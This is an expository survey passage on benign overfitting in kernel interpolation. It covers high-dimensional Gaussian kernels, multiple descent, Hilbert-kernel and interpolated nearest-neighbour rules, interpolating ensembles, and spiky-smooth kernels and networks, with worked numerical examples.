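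With d fixed, Medvedev and colleagues find that the Gaussian kernel is inconsistent for every choice of bandwidth, in line with the theorems for Laplace and Matérn kernels. They also compare it with the null predictor, which always outputs zero and whose excess risk is the mean square of f. The spacing on the sphere is of order n^(-1/(d−1)), because its surface has d − 1 dimensions. The outcome depends on how the bandwidth γ compares with it:

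- If γ/spacing tends to zero, the predicted risk stays finite, but in the limit it is no better than that of the null predictor.
- If γ/spacing tends to infinity, so does the predicted risk.
- If the ratio stays between two positive constants, the risk is bounded, but it is worse than that of the null predictor once the noise is strong enough.

The infinite risk of wide kernels does not occur on a regular grid, where the error from noise levelled off at σ². Random inputs leave irregular gaps, where a very smooth interpolant can take values far outside the range of the labels.

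Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether the interpolant can beat the null predictor when γ is comparable to the spacing and the noise is weak. The grid calculation in the previous section suggests it can, because the best bandwidth for f² = σ² gave an excess risk of 0.63σ², compared with σ² for the null predictor. So "usually worse than predicting zero" is a fair summary only when the data are noisy or the bandwidth is badly chosen.

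Logarithmic growth of d is still too slow for harmless interpolation, even though it keeps the points far apart. If d = log₂ n, the spacing stays at 1/2, and the volume argument behind the Laplace theorem would not rule out consistency. But Medvedev and colleagues show that the predicted risk stays above σ² by a fixed proportion for rotation-invariant kernels whose low-degree eigenvalues are not too small. At d = 20, for example, n is 1,048,576. There are 834,900 directions up to degree 7, which is 80% of n, and 2,877,875 up to degree 8, which is 2.7 times n. Successive totals differ by a bounded factor near n, so there is never a wide gap between the directions that the data can determine and those that can absorb noise.

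Medvedev and colleagues consider a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth when d grows like exp(√(log n)), which is faster than any power of log n but slower than any power of n. They prove that the predicted risk tends to the noise variance σ² along the sequence d = 16, n = 65,536; then d = 256, n = 2^64; and so on. This was the first example of benign overfitting for this kernel with sub-polynomial growth in dimension.

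They also give an explicit finite-sample bound, but it is too optimistic at these sizes. At d = 16, it puts the excess from noise at about 16% of σ². However, there are 69,768 directions up to degree 6, only 6% more than n, and with γ = 1 the risk formula gives an excess of the order of σ². The limit is unaffected because the blocks eventually move far apart, but no real data set is large enough to benefit.

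### Why more data can make things worse

Most of the theory assumes that n grows like a power of d, n = d^a. For a fixed degree k, the number of directions grows like d^k. Let l be the whole-number part of a. The data then determine about d^l coefficients, and about d^(l+1) directions of the next degree are available for noise. Inserting these into the effective-rank expression k*/n + n/R_{k*} gives a noise error of order

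σ²(d^(l−a) + d^(a−l−1)).

*On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants and Restricted Lower Isometry* (Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai, 2019) proves this as an upper bound when a > 1 and the inputs have independent coordinates. For d = 100, ignoring constants, the bound gives the following.

| Sample size n | Exponent a | Noise error (multiple of σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.0 |
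| 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 1.0 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 data points makes the bound five times worse. When a is a whole number, n is about as large as the number of coefficients in one block. The data then barely determine these coefficients, and solving for them amplifies the noise. With far fewer points, the block could absorb noise harmlessly, and with far more, the data would determine its coefficients accurately. The exact peaks occur at somewhat smaller n than in the table, because a block of degree k has about d^k/k! coefficients, which for k = 2 is about 5,000 instead of 10,000.

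Liang and colleagues call this pattern multiple descent. In a simulation with n = 5,000 and varying d, the noise error peaked where the theory predicted. Between peaks, the lowest noise error is of order d^(-1/2) for every l. Adding data at a fixed d therefore cannot push the error below that order, but raising d can.

An upper bound with peaks doesn't prove that the error has peaks. Zhang, Lu and Lin (2024), in *The Phase Diagram of Kernel Interpolation in Large Dimensions*, supplied the matching lower bound for smooth rotation-invariant kernels and inputs spread uniformly over the sphere. When a is a whole number, the noise error is of order σ² and interpolation is inconsistent. For every other a > 0 it is consistent, provided f is smooth in a sense that they measure with an index t. The RKHS corresponds to t = 1, larger values mean smoother functions, and t = 0 allows every square-integrable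 function. The total excess risk is of order

d^(l−a) + d^(a−l−1) + d^(-(l+1)t).

Zhang and colleagues also compare this error with the best rate any method can achieve, and find that interpolation attains that rate only if t is below a threshold. For a > 0.5, the threshold is never above 0.5, so interpolation is suboptimal for every f that satisfies their assumptions with t = 1. This is because the noise error does not shrink when f is smoother, whereas other methods can use the extra smoothness to average away more noise. The threshold separates optimal from suboptimal interpolation, and there are consistent cases on both sides of it, although the survey *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) presents it as a comprehensive answer to when benign overfitting occurs.

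### What the kernel can still learn

The smoothness condition is much stronger than it looks, because it in effect requires f to become a very simple function as the dimension grows. In these results, the eigenvalue for degree k is of order d^(-k), and the condition limits the share of f's mean square in degree k to order d^(-kt). For t = 1 and d = 100, the quadratic part of f can then account for only about 1/10,000 of its mean square.

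Without this assumption, at t = 0, the excess risk for non-integer a tends to the mean square of the part of f above degree l, because the interpolant learns only the best polynomial of degree l. If half the variance of f is linear in the inputs and half comes from terms of degree 3, then with n = d^1.5 the excess risk tends to half the variance of f. Noise contributes nothing to that limit, and the fit still beats the null predictor.

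This happens because the kernel is rotation-invariant, so the large blocks of equal eigenvalues that absorb noise also absorb any signal in them. Suppose f is the product of two coordinates, x_1x_2, in 784 dimensions. A method restricted to those two coordinates could learn f from a handful of examples. A rotation-invariant kernel gives the same eigenvalue to all 307,719 directions of degree 2, so it has to estimate every one of them, which takes a sample of about that order even if the labels are noiseless.

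The limit on the target's degree loosens when d grows more slowly with the sample size. Under the sub-polynomial scaling of Medvedev and colleagues, the target can be a polynomial whose degree grows like log d, so any fixed degree is eventually allowed. The sample sizes, however, become enormous.

Real inputs rarely have the same variance in every direction, and less is known about the limit when the variances differ. Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar (2025), in *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices*, studied Gaussian inputs with unequal variances and replaced d with an effective dimension, the sum of the variances. When n equals the effective dimension raised to the power a, earlier general results showed only that the kernel matrix is close to one built from polynomials of degree up to 2a, rounded down. Kaushik and colleagues lowered this degree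 to 4a/3, rounded down, and proved a corresponding lower bound on the signal that the fit misses. At a = 1.5, the highest degree drops from 3 to 2. The conjectured highest degree is the value of a rounded down, which would be 1 in this example. The conjecture has already been proved for inputs with equal variances.

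## Consistent interpolation in any dimension with singular weights

Interpolation of noisy data can also be consistent when d stays fixed, even in one dimension. The first proof dates from 1998, twenty years before Rakhlin and Zhai's theorem, and applies to a weighted average of the labels in which each label's weight becomes infinite at its own data point.

### Why an infinite weight forces interpolation

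In 1964 Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson separately proposed estimating a regression function by

f̂(x) = Σ w(r_i)·y_i / Σ w(r_i),

where r_i is the distance from x to x_i and w is a weight that decreases with distance. Statisticians call w a kernel too, but the rule is not kernel ridgeless regression: it takes its weights directly from the distances and inverts no matrix. With an ordinary weight, such as a Gaussian bump, it does not interpolate, because at x_1 the other labels still have a say.

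Now let w(r) = r^(-a) for some exponent a > 0. Both sums become infinite as x approaches x_1, but their ratio does not. Multiplying the numerator and the denominator by r_1^a gives

f̂(x) = [y_1 + Σ (r_1/r_i)^a·y_i] / [1 + Σ (r_1/r_i)^a],

with the sums running over the other data points. As r_1 goes to zero, so does every term in both sums, and the prediction tends to y_1. It can never be infinite, since an average with positive weights lies between the smallest and the largest label. Suppose nine data points are at distance 1 from the query, one is closer, and a = 1. The close point has 53% of the total weight at distance 0.1, 92% at 0.01 and 99% at 0.001.

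Donald Shepard used such weights in 1968 to draw surfaces through irregularly spaced measurements on a map. He and his successors in the 1980s studied the geometry of these surfaces but gave no guarantees for noisy data.

### The Hilbert kernel estimate

Devroye, Györfi and Krzyzak (1998) proved the first such guarantee, for the weight 1/r^d, in *The Hilbert Kernel Regression Estimate*. They assumed only that the inputs have a density and that the labels are bounded. Under these assumptions, the average absolute difference between f̂ and f tends to zero in probability for every fixed d. The mean squared difference also tends to zero because both functions are bounded, so the rule is consistent. However, the estimate at a given point can still fail to converge as a single data set grows. The rule has no bandwidth or other parameter to tune.

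To see why the exponent d works, rank the data points by their distance from x. A ball of radius r around x contains about C·n·r^d points for some constant C, so the i-th nearest neighbour lies where C·n·r^d is about i. Its weight 1/r^d is then about C·n/i. The factor C·n cancels in the ratio, and the i-th neighbour has weight 1/i in every dimension. (A larger exponent would leave the nearest label a fixed share of the total, and a smaller one would give distant points too much.)

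The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is about ln n + 0.58, so the nearest point's share falls like 1/ln n, which is slow but enough to make every label's influence vanish as n grows. If the weights were exactly 1/i, the noise left in a prediction would have variance σ² times the sum of the squared shares, or about 1.64σ²/(ln n + 0.58)².

This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that every query is at the typical distance from its nearest neighbour, when a few are much closer. In *Parameter-free Statistically Consistent Interpolation*, Mitra and Sire worked out the exact behaviour for random data and found that the noise error is σ²/ln n to leading order.

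| | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the nearest neighbour, weights 1/i | 13.4% | 6.9% |
| Remaining noise variance, weights 1/i | 2.9% of σ² | 0.8% of σ² |
| Remaining noise variance, random data (leading term) | 14.5% of σ² | 7.2% of σ² |

Mitra and Sire also derived the average shape of a spike, which explains the difference between the last two rows. Let p be the probability that a new input falls within distance r of a given data point. At that distance, the data point's expected share of the prediction is about 1/(1 + p·n·ln n). This share is one half when p = 1/(n ln n), so the n balls in which a single noisy label dominates have a combined probability of about 1/ln n. In terms of the rough spike calculation, the ratio of spike width to spacing is (ln n)^(-1/d), which tends to zero, as consistency requires, but slowly.

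Halving the noise error requires squaring the sample size. Reducing it from 7.2% to 3.6% of σ² takes 10^12 points, and reducing it to 1% takes about 10^43.

The estimate of f also improves slowly, because the weights have a long tail. Of a million data points, the nearest thousand have about 52% of the weight and the other 999,000 have the rest, so every prediction is pulled towards the labels of distant points. Mitra and Sire prove that this error eventually becomes smaller than the noise error wherever the density of inputs is positive. They describe the convergence rate as independent of dimension, which is correct but not much of an advantage, since 1/ln n is slower than any power of n.

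### Cutting off the tail

Two changes make the rule much faster: ignoring distant points and using a milder singularity. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin and colleagues combined them in a weighted and interpolated nearest-neighbour rule. It averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours with weights

(r_i / r_(k+1))^(-a), where 0 < a < d/2.

Dividing by r_(k+1), the distance to the next neighbour, simplifies the analysis without changing the prediction. Setting a = 0 gives the plain k-nearest-neighbour rule, and as a grows the rule approaches 1-NN. The weighted rule interpolates for any a > 0 and any k.

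The theorem assumes inputs spread uniformly over a bounded region without very thin spikes, noise with variance at most σ², and a target with Hölder smoothness α between 0 and 1, meaning that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖^α

for some constant L. (This α has nothing to do with the Matérn parameter.) With α = 1, the slope of f is at most L. With α = 1/2, f may have sharper corners, like the graph of a square root at zero.

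The error again has two parts. All k neighbours lie within r_(k+1) of the query, and this distance is of order (k/n)^(1/d). Averaging their labels in place of f(x) therefore costs at most about

L²·(k/n)^(2α/d).

For the noise part, fix r_(k+1). The k neighbours are then independent random points in a ball of that radius. Let t be the distance of one of them from the centre, as a fraction of the radius. Its density is d·t^(d−1), so the average squared weight is

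∫ t^(-2a) · d·t^(d−1) dt = d/(d − 2a),

with t running from 0 to 1. The integral is finite only if a < d/2, and this is where the exponent condition enters. Every weight is at least 1, so the k weights add up to at least k. Dividing by k² and adding up k terms bounds the noise error by

σ²·d / ((d − 2a)·k),

apart from a constant for the boundary of the region and a term that falls exponentially in k.

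The two parts balance at k = n^(2α/(2α+d)), and the excess risk is then of order

n^(-2α/(2α+d)).

This is the minimax rate for such targets, meaning that no method, interpolating or not, has a better rate for the worst f in the class. An early version of the paper proved a slower rate. Belkin and colleagues credit the work on truncated kernels described below with prompting a tighter analysis.

The condition a < d/2 loosens as d grows because a smaller share of a ball's volume lies near its centre. The inner half of the radius contains half the volume in one dimension, an eighth in three and about a thousandth in ten, so very large weights become rare. For large k, an exact factor can replace the bound. The average weight is d/(d − a), and the noise error is (d − a)²/(d(d − 2a)) times that of a plain average of k labels.

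The table applies these formulas to a million data points with α = 1, ignoring constants in the second and third columns.

| Dimension d | Neighbours k | Order of the excess risk | Upper limit for a | Noise relative to a plain average, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 251 | 0.004 | 1.5 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 50 | 1.00002 |

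So interpolating increases the noise error by 80% on a line and by practically nothing in ten dimensions, but the rule as a whole works far better on the line. In 100 dimensions, a million points are enough to average over only about one neighbour, which is 1-NN, and averaging ten labels would take 10^51 points. The triangulation rule has the same trade-off.

### A fixed radius

Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, reached the same rate with a slightly different rule. It gives the weight r^(-a) to every data point within a fixed radius h of the query and ignores the rest. If no points lie within that radius, it predicts zero. The density of the inputs must lie between two positive constants but need not be uniform.

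A ball of radius h contains about n·h^d data points, and this number plays the role of k. The error from using labels at a distance is at most of order h^(2α). The noise error is of order σ²/(n·h^d), again provided that a < d/2, which comes from the same integral. Balancing the two errors gives h = n^(-1/(2α+d)) and the rate n^(-2α/(2α+d)). The probability that the ball is empty falls exponentially in n·h^d, so this case adds almost nothing to the error. The bound holds at every fixed point in the support of the inputs, not just on average, and it extends to α up to 2 if the density is also smooth.

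On a line with α = 1 and a million points, h is 0.01, which is 10,000 times the spacing. The spikes are much narrower than the spacing. A data point outweighs all the others together only within about h·k^(-1/a) of itself, and the n balls of this radius take up a share of the space of order

k^(1 − d/a).

For a = 0.4, d = 1 and k = 10,000, the share is about one millionth. At a = d/2 it is 1/k, as large as the noise left by averaging k labels. When a is below d/2, the share is smaller, so the spikes don't affect the rate. When a is between d/2 and d, the spikes dominate the noise error, which still goes to zero as k grows, but more slowly than 1/k. The exponent condition a < d/2 is therefore needed for the optimal rate but not for consistency.

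The width of the average and the width of the spikes are separate choices here, whereas the Laplace kernel has only γ for both. Bartlett and colleagues point out that, as a result, the rule fits the training labels perfectly for every h, so its training error cannot be used to tell whether h is too large or too small. A user would have to choose h on held-out data.

### Whether interpolation can improve predictions

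Xing, Song and Cheng (2018), in *Statistical Optimality of Interpolated Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, replaced the power r^(-a) with a logarithm, 1 − c·log(r_i/r_(k+1)), which grows so slowly near zero that its average square is finite in every dimension. They proved optimal rates for regression and for classification, where the earlier bound was too weak. An optimal rate doesn't determine whether the singularity helps or hurts at a given sample size. In their experiments, the interpolating rule did better than plain k-NN, and they conjectured that it has the same rate with a smaller constant.

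Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Benefit of Interpolation in Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, confirmed this for power weights with a < d/3 and a smoother target, for which the rate is n^(-4/(d+4)). Relative to plain k-NN with the same k, the noise error is multiplied by

(d − a)² / (d(d − 2a)) = 1 + a²/(d(d − 2a)),

and the squared error from distant labels is multiplied by

[(d − a)(d + 2) / (d(d + 2 − a))]².

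When a is small, the first factor increases in proportion to a², while the second decreases in proportion to a. A small positive exponent is therefore always better than none, but a large enough one is worse. With d = 2 and the best k for each exponent, a = 0.36 lowers the excess risk by 3.6%, while a = 0.66 raises it by about 4%.

This gain probably does not come from interpolation. Xing and colleagues' comparison includes an optimally weighted nearest-neighbour rule, whose weights also favour close neighbours but remain finite, so it does not interpolate. This rule has a lower risk than the interpolating rule in every dimension. The next table gives values from their formulas.

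| Dimension d | Best exponent a | Reduction in excess risk against k-NN, interpolating | Reduction, optimal finite weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 1.15 | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 29 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

A singular weight favours close neighbours, which helps because their labels are more relevant, but it also adds a spike that does not improve prediction. Both gains shrink in high dimension, where the k nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance and any sensible weights are nearly equal. The same ratios apply to the excess misclassification rate.

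### Interpolating ensembles

Wyner and colleagues suggested that interpolation helps explain the success of AdaBoost and random forests, but they did not prove that an ensemble can interpolate noisy labels and still be consistent. Wang and Scott (2022), in *Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel*, constructed such an ensemble for inputs on a sphere of any dimension.

Each member of the ensemble cuts the sphere into cells with random planes through its centre and classifies an input by a vote of the training points in the same cell. The ensemble adds up the votes over infinitely many partitions, so two points influence each other in proportion to how often they share a cell, with each partition counted by its weight. With equal weights, this influence could never exceed 1, and the ensemble would have no singularity. Wang and Scott therefore let the weights grow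 without bound.

A short calculation shows how this produces the Hilbert weight. A random plane separates two points at angle φ with probability φ/π, so they stay together after m cuts with probability (1 − φ/π)^m. If the partitions with m cuts have the same total weight for every m = 0, 1, 2, …, the influences form a geometric series that sums to π/φ. On a surface of dimension d, total weights that grow like m^(d−1) give (π/φ)^d instead. This is the singular weight from the 1998 theorem of Devroye and colleagues, with distance measured along the sphere. Wang and Scott prove that the theorem also holds on such curved spaces, so the classifier reproduces every training label and its error still tends to the Bayes risk, provided the inputs have a density.

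The result shows that a consistent interpolating ensemble exists, but little follows from it about the ensembles in common use. The random planes ignore the data, whereas AdaBoost and most random forests use the labels to choose their cuts. The theorem also gives no rate, and at short distances the rule is the same as the one whose noise error falls like 1/ln n. In 2022, Wang and Scott still listed as open the question of whether any form of boosting can interpolate noisy labels and be consistent.

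### Why the kernel theorems do not apply

These rules show that harmless interpolation doesn't require high dimension. They don't contradict Rakhlin and Zhai, whose theorem is about the minimum-norm interpolant. The inconsistency theorems apply to fits whose norm in some fixed space is within a fixed factor of the smallest. A singular weighted average minimises no such norm, so its spikes can be arbitrarily steep.

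On a line, the formula for f̂ shows that the fit close to a data point has the form y_1 + B·r^a for some number B. Its slope is proportional to r^(a−1), so the integral of the squared slope, which is part of the Laplace norm, is finite only if a > 1/2. The guarantee of the optimal rate on a line requires a < 1/2, so every power-weight fit it covers has an infinite Laplace norm, apart from exceptional data sets in which B is zero at every point.

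In higher dimensions the Laplace norm can be finite, for example with d = 3, a = 1 and a version of the truncated weight that falls smoothly to zero at radius h. But by the lower bound of Karhadkar and colleagues, the excess risk can then vanish only if the ratio of this norm to the smallest possible one grows without limit, though perhaps slowly.

It is less clear how much we can learn from the singular rules about the methods people use. Belkin and colleagues distinguish direct methods, which compute a prediction from nearby labels, from inverse methods, which solve for a function that fits the data. Kernel machines, neural networks and boosting are inverse methods, and direct ones are rarely the most accurate in practice. For a minimum-norm kernel method to interpolate in the same way in fixed dimension, its norm would have to change with n so that narrow spikes add little to it while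 it still constrains the smooth part of the fit.

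## Consistent interpolation in any dimension with spiky kernels

Haas and colleagues constructed a norm of this kind. They started from the decomposition f̂ = f̂₀ + Δ, which Bartlett and colleagues had used to explain benign overfitting in high dimension, and built the spiky part Δ into the kernel. The resulting minimum-norm interpolant is consistent in every fixed dimension. They conclude that "the smoothness of the estimators, and not the dimension, is the key", and that benign overfitting is possible if and only if the fit has large enough derivatives.

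### A kernel with two widths

Their spiky-smooth kernel is a sum,

k(x, x′) = k₀(x, x′) + ρ·k_γ(x, x′).

Here k₀ is an ordinary kernel that does not depend on n, such as a Laplace kernel of bandwidth 1. The second kernel, k_γ, has a very small bandwidth γ that shrinks as n grows, and ρ > 0 is its height.

On the training inputs, the narrow kernel's matrix K_γ is almost the identity. Its diagonal entries are 1, and its off-diagonal entries are exp(−r/γ) for two points at distance r. With 1,000 random points in two dimensions, the closest pair is about 0.001 apart. At γ = 0.000064, the entry for that pair is about 0.0000002, and all the off-diagonal entries in a row add up to less than 0.0002. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue of K_γ is then within 0.0002 of 1, so

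K ≈ K₀ + ρI.

Let a = (K₀ + ρI)^(-1) y. The interpolant is approximately

f̂(x) = k₀(x, X)a + ρ·k_γ(x, X)a.

The first term is ridge regression with the kernel k₀ and the penalty λ = ρ/n. The second term is nearly zero unless x is within a few multiples of γ of some training input x_i, where it rises to ρa_i. Since (K₀ + ρI)a = y, ρa_i equals the label y_i minus the ridge fit at x_i. For example, if there is a single data point with label 3, k₀(x_1, x_1) = 1 and ρ = 0.5, then a_1 = 2. At x_1, the first term is 2 and the second term adds 1 to match the label.

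The norm leads to the same result. In the RKHS of the summed kernel, the squared norm of a function is the smallest value of ‖g‖₀² + ‖h‖_γ²/ρ over all ways of splitting it into g + h, where the two norms belong to k₀ and k_γ. If the spikes in h do not overlap, ‖h‖_γ² is about the sum of their squared heights. Minimum-norm interpolation therefore minimises

‖g‖₀² + (1/ρ) Σ (y_i − g(x_i))²,

which is the ridge objective multiplied by n/ρ. A spike costs its squared height divided by ρ, no matter how small γ is. In a fixed Laplace norm, by contrast, the cost of a spike grows without limit as it narrows.

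If the narrow kernel had zero width, the approximation would be exact, as in the extreme case in the first section. Haas and colleagues note that such a kernel gives consistency for every input distribution without point masses, but they use a continuous kernel because they also want to translate it into a neural network.

### The consistency theorem

For inputs with a bounded density and labels with a finite mean square, the interpolant is consistent whatever the regression function, provided that

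- k₀ is universal, meaning that its RKHS contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function,
- the penalty λ = ρ/n satisfies λ → 0 and nλ⁴ → ∞, and
- k_γ is a Laplace kernel with γ ≤ n^(-(2+α)/d) / ((9/4 + α/2) ln n) for some fixed α > 0.

For example, λ = n^(-1/5) meets the second condition. The penalty must tend to zero so that the ridge fit can follow f, but slowly enough for the noise to average out. The proof shows that the mean squared difference between the interpolant and the ridge fit tends to zero. Ridge regression is known to be consistent, so the interpolant is too. Gaussian and Matérn spikes also work if they are narrow enough.

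Haas and colleagues state the second condition for ρ instead of λ, which appears to be a slip. They take it from a theorem on ridge regression, where the penalty adds nλ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, whereas the spikes add ρ. As written, the condition allows ρ = n^(-1/5), which corresponds to λ = ρ/n = n^(-6/5). For a Laplace kernel on a ten-dimensional sphere, their lower bound shows that the expected excess risk cannot vanish when λ is of order n^(-11/10), and n^(-6/5) is smaller still. The proof works if ρ = nλ, but ρ then grows with n.

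The condition on γ depends strongly on dimension. The table evaluates it for n = 1,000, ignoring constants in the distances.

| | d = 2 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spacing, n^(-1/d) | 0.032 | 0.71 |
| Closest pair, n^(-2/d) | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Largest permitted γ, α close to 0 | 0.000064 | 0.032 |
| Largest permitted γ, α = 1 | 0.0000017 | 0.019 |
| Largest γ as a share of the spacing, α close to 0 | 0.2% | 4.6% |

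The exponent is chosen so that even the closest pair of points does not share a spike. A larger α makes sharing less likely, because the probability that some pair is closer together than n^(-(2+α)/d) is at most of order n^(-α). At n = 1,000, this bound is of order 0.1% for α = 1, but it gives almost no protection when α is close to zero.

These widths are sufficient, but the spikes probably don't need to be nearly this narrow, especially in high dimension. By the rough volume calculation, spikes half as wide as the spacing would fill only about a millionth of the space at d = 20. In simulations with n = 1,000 on a two-dimensional sphere, Haas and colleagues found that the error fell and then levelled off as the spikes narrowed. Spikes that were too wide increased the error much more when both kernels were Gaussian than when both were Laplace, but with thin spikes and a well-tuned ρ the Gaussian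 version was more accurate.

The construction can also be fast. Suppose f belongs to a Sobolev space of order t, the smooth kernel k₀ has an order s larger than both t and d/2, and the noise has moderately light tails. With λ of order n^(-2s/(2t+d)) and slightly narrower spikes, the excess risk is at most of order

n^(-2t/(2t+d)) · (log n)².

If t > d/2, this rate is optimal up to the logarithmic factor. Well-tuned ridge regression attains the same rate, so interpolation neither improves nor worsens it.

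### From kernels to activation functions

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a wide network depends on its activation function, the function that each hidden unit applies to its input. Haas and colleagues proved that overfitting with the NTK of a ReLU network is inconsistent in fixed dimension. They then asked which activation function would produce a spiky-smooth kernel.

Their answer uses a 2022 theorem by Simon, Anand and DeWeese. It covers kernels on the sphere that depend only on the inner product of the two inputs, by a formula that defines a kernel in every dimension. For each of them, there is an activation function that makes it the NTK of a two-layer network. For a narrow Gaussian kernel of bandwidth γ, one such function is close to a small, fast sine wave,

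γ·sin(√2·u/γ + π/4),

where u is the input to the hidden unit. (Haas and colleagues write γ for what is γ² here.)

Such a small wave can have a large effect because the training updates to the hidden weights depend on the slope of the activation function. The wave's slope is √2·cos(√2·u/γ + π/4), whose amplitude does not shrink with γ. For Gaussian random weights, the inputs to one hidden unit at x and x′ differ by a Gaussian variable with standard deviation ‖x − x′‖. Averaging the product of the two slopes over many units gives the narrow Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²). The units' waves can therefore add up at a training point, but a few multiples of γ away they are out of phase and cancel.

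Adding √ρ times the wave to a standard activation function gives a spiky-smooth network. Haas and colleagues prove that this addition is accurate when both components come from Gaussian kernels. Their support for adding a sine wave to ReLU is experimental.

They drew 15 points at random from the unit circle, with labels y = x_1 + ε and noise of variance 0.25. Even a perfect predictor therefore has a root-mean-square error of 0.5 on new labels. They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units for 2,500 passes through the data, once with ReLU and once with

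ReLU(u) + 0.01·(sin(100u) + cos(100u)).

This corresponds to γ ≈ 0.014, about 3% of the average gap between points on the circle. The plain ReLU network's test error rose as the network fitted the noise. The modified network quickly reached zero training error, and its test error fell throughout training to nearly the optimum. Removing the wave from the trained network while keeping the weights left a smooth curve close to the true function, so the wave had fitted the noise.

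The result held on average over 100 repetitions with new data and new initial weights. The ReLU networks were right on average but varied widely from one data set to the next. The modified ones were slightly biased towards zero and varied much less, as expected from a ridge penalty. They did about as well as a ReLU network stopped at the best possible moment, so the wave served as a substitute for early stopping. Other amplitudes and frequencies worked less well, and Haas and colleagues don't know how to choose these values for deeper networks or more complex data.

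Their consistency theorem applies to the kernel, not to a network of finite width. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves a version for finite networks, keeping ReLU unchanged and putting the spikes into the initial weights. Almost all hidden units are initially active only on a tiny cap of the sphere, and the caps shrink as n grows. For bounded labels and inputs distributed uniformly over the sphere, the trained network converges to an interpolant whose excess risk tends to zero.

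For the choices that give their explicit rate, their proof requires a width of at least order n⁸, far beyond that of any real network. They also computed the corresponding kernel fit for a linear function on an ordinary sphere. The fit's mean excess risk fell from 14% of σ² at n = 250 to 0.6% at n = 4,000.

### Why the inconsistency theorems do not apply

Rakhlin and Zhai allow any bandwidth, so a kernel can change with n and still fall under their theorem. But they fix the kernel's shape, which ties the spikes and the smooth part to one γ, whereas the spiky-smooth kernel allows the two to be scaled separately.

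In the grid calculation of Beaglehole and colleagues, the interpolant divides each component of the labels among a group of frequencies. A single bell-shaped kernel cannot spread the noise this way without also diluting the signal. A spiky-smooth kernel can, because its Fourier transform has a tall peak at low frequencies, which preserves the signal, on top of a long, low plateau, which spreads the noise.

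Suppose there are 1,000 groups, each with a plateau of 100 coefficients equal to 0.001, and ten of them also contain a low-frequency coefficient of 1. In those ten groups, the low-frequency coefficient makes up 1/1.1, or 91%, of the total. A signal at that frequency keeps 91% of its amplitude, and its squared error is about 0.8% of f². In the other 990 groups, the noise is split evenly among 100 frequencies, which reduces its contribution to a hundredth. Averaged over all groups, noise adds about 1.8% of σ². Beaglehole and colleagues' theorem excludes such plateaus. According to Haas and colleagues, the paper containing that theorem also proposed a special case of the spiky-smooth kernel but did not quantify its error.

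The plateau has to reach further as n grows. If both components are Laplace kernels, then for any fixed ρ and γ the RKHS is the same as that of the ordinary Laplace kernel, and the norms agree up to constants. Each kernel in the sequence, if held fixed as n grows, is therefore inconsistent wherever the Laplace kernel is. For example, a spike of width 0.000064, chosen for 1,000 points in the plane, is as wide as the spacing between points once there are about 240 million of them. Consistency is a property of the whole sequence of kernels. The equivalence of their norms does not determine their accuracy, because the constants get worse as n grows.

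### Dimension or derivatives

This is arguably ridge regression under another name. Haas and colleagues call ρ a "quasi-regularization" and recommend setting it to the best ridge penalty. The user chooses how much to smooth, as in ridge regression, and the spikes then make the function fit the labels exactly. The construction does not improve on ridge regression's predictions.

The objection doesn't affect the theorem, since the fit is a true minimum-norm interpolant. It also applies to the high-dimensional case, where a curved kernel likewise adds a multiple of the identity to K. In high dimension, the penalty arises from kernels people already used, whereas in fixed dimension someone has to design a kernel that produces it. Harmless kernel interpolation is therefore possible in low dimension, but the spiky-smooth kernel does not explain why standard kernels did well on data such as MNIST.

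Raising the dimension reduces the squared RKHS norm that an ordinary kernel needs to fit noise, and adding a spike to the kernel reduces it directly. Park and colleagues proved that a predictor in the RKHS of a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ κ can have zero training error only if its expected squared norm is at least nσ²/(4κ). This bound holds in every dimension, and for n = 1,000 and σ² = κ = 1 it is 250. With a Laplace kernel of bandwidth 1, interpolation requires a squared norm of order n^((d+1)/d), ignoring constants that depend on d. For the same n, that is 10,000 when d = 3 but only about 1,400 when d = 20. The spiky-smooth kernel can fit the noise with a squared norm of at most about nσ²/ρ, which for ρ ≥ 1 is within a factor of eight of the lower bound in any dimension.

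Large derivatives do not guarantee consistency, because a plain Laplace kernel with a tiny bandwidth produces very steep spikes but fails to recover the signal between them. They are also not always necessary, because the ordinary minimum-norm interpolant, which by definition has the smallest possible norm, can be consistent when d grows with n.

Even for spiky kernels, dimension affects how steep the fit has to be. At the largest permitted widths for n = 1,000, a spike of height σ has a slope of about 16,000σ in two dimensions and 31σ in 20 dimensions. Dimension also affects how well any method can estimate f. For t = 2, ignoring logarithmic factors, a thousandfold increase in data divides the bound on the excess risk by 100 when d = 2 and by about three when d = 20.

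### What is still in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about wording, since the two sides' theorems don't contradict each other. Rakhlin and Zhai's title is about Laplace kernels, while the statement that dimension is not the key is about all kernels one could design. Later papers tend to repeat whichever claim supports their argument. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) treats earlier results as evidence that benign overfitting requires high dimension. That claim is too broad unless it is limited to standard kernels. *Benign Overfitting with Quantum Kernels* (2025) cites the spiky-smooth kernel as a way to achieve benign overfitting in fixed dimension. A ridge fit with spikes counts as overfitting under the usual definition, which is fitting noisy labels exactly.

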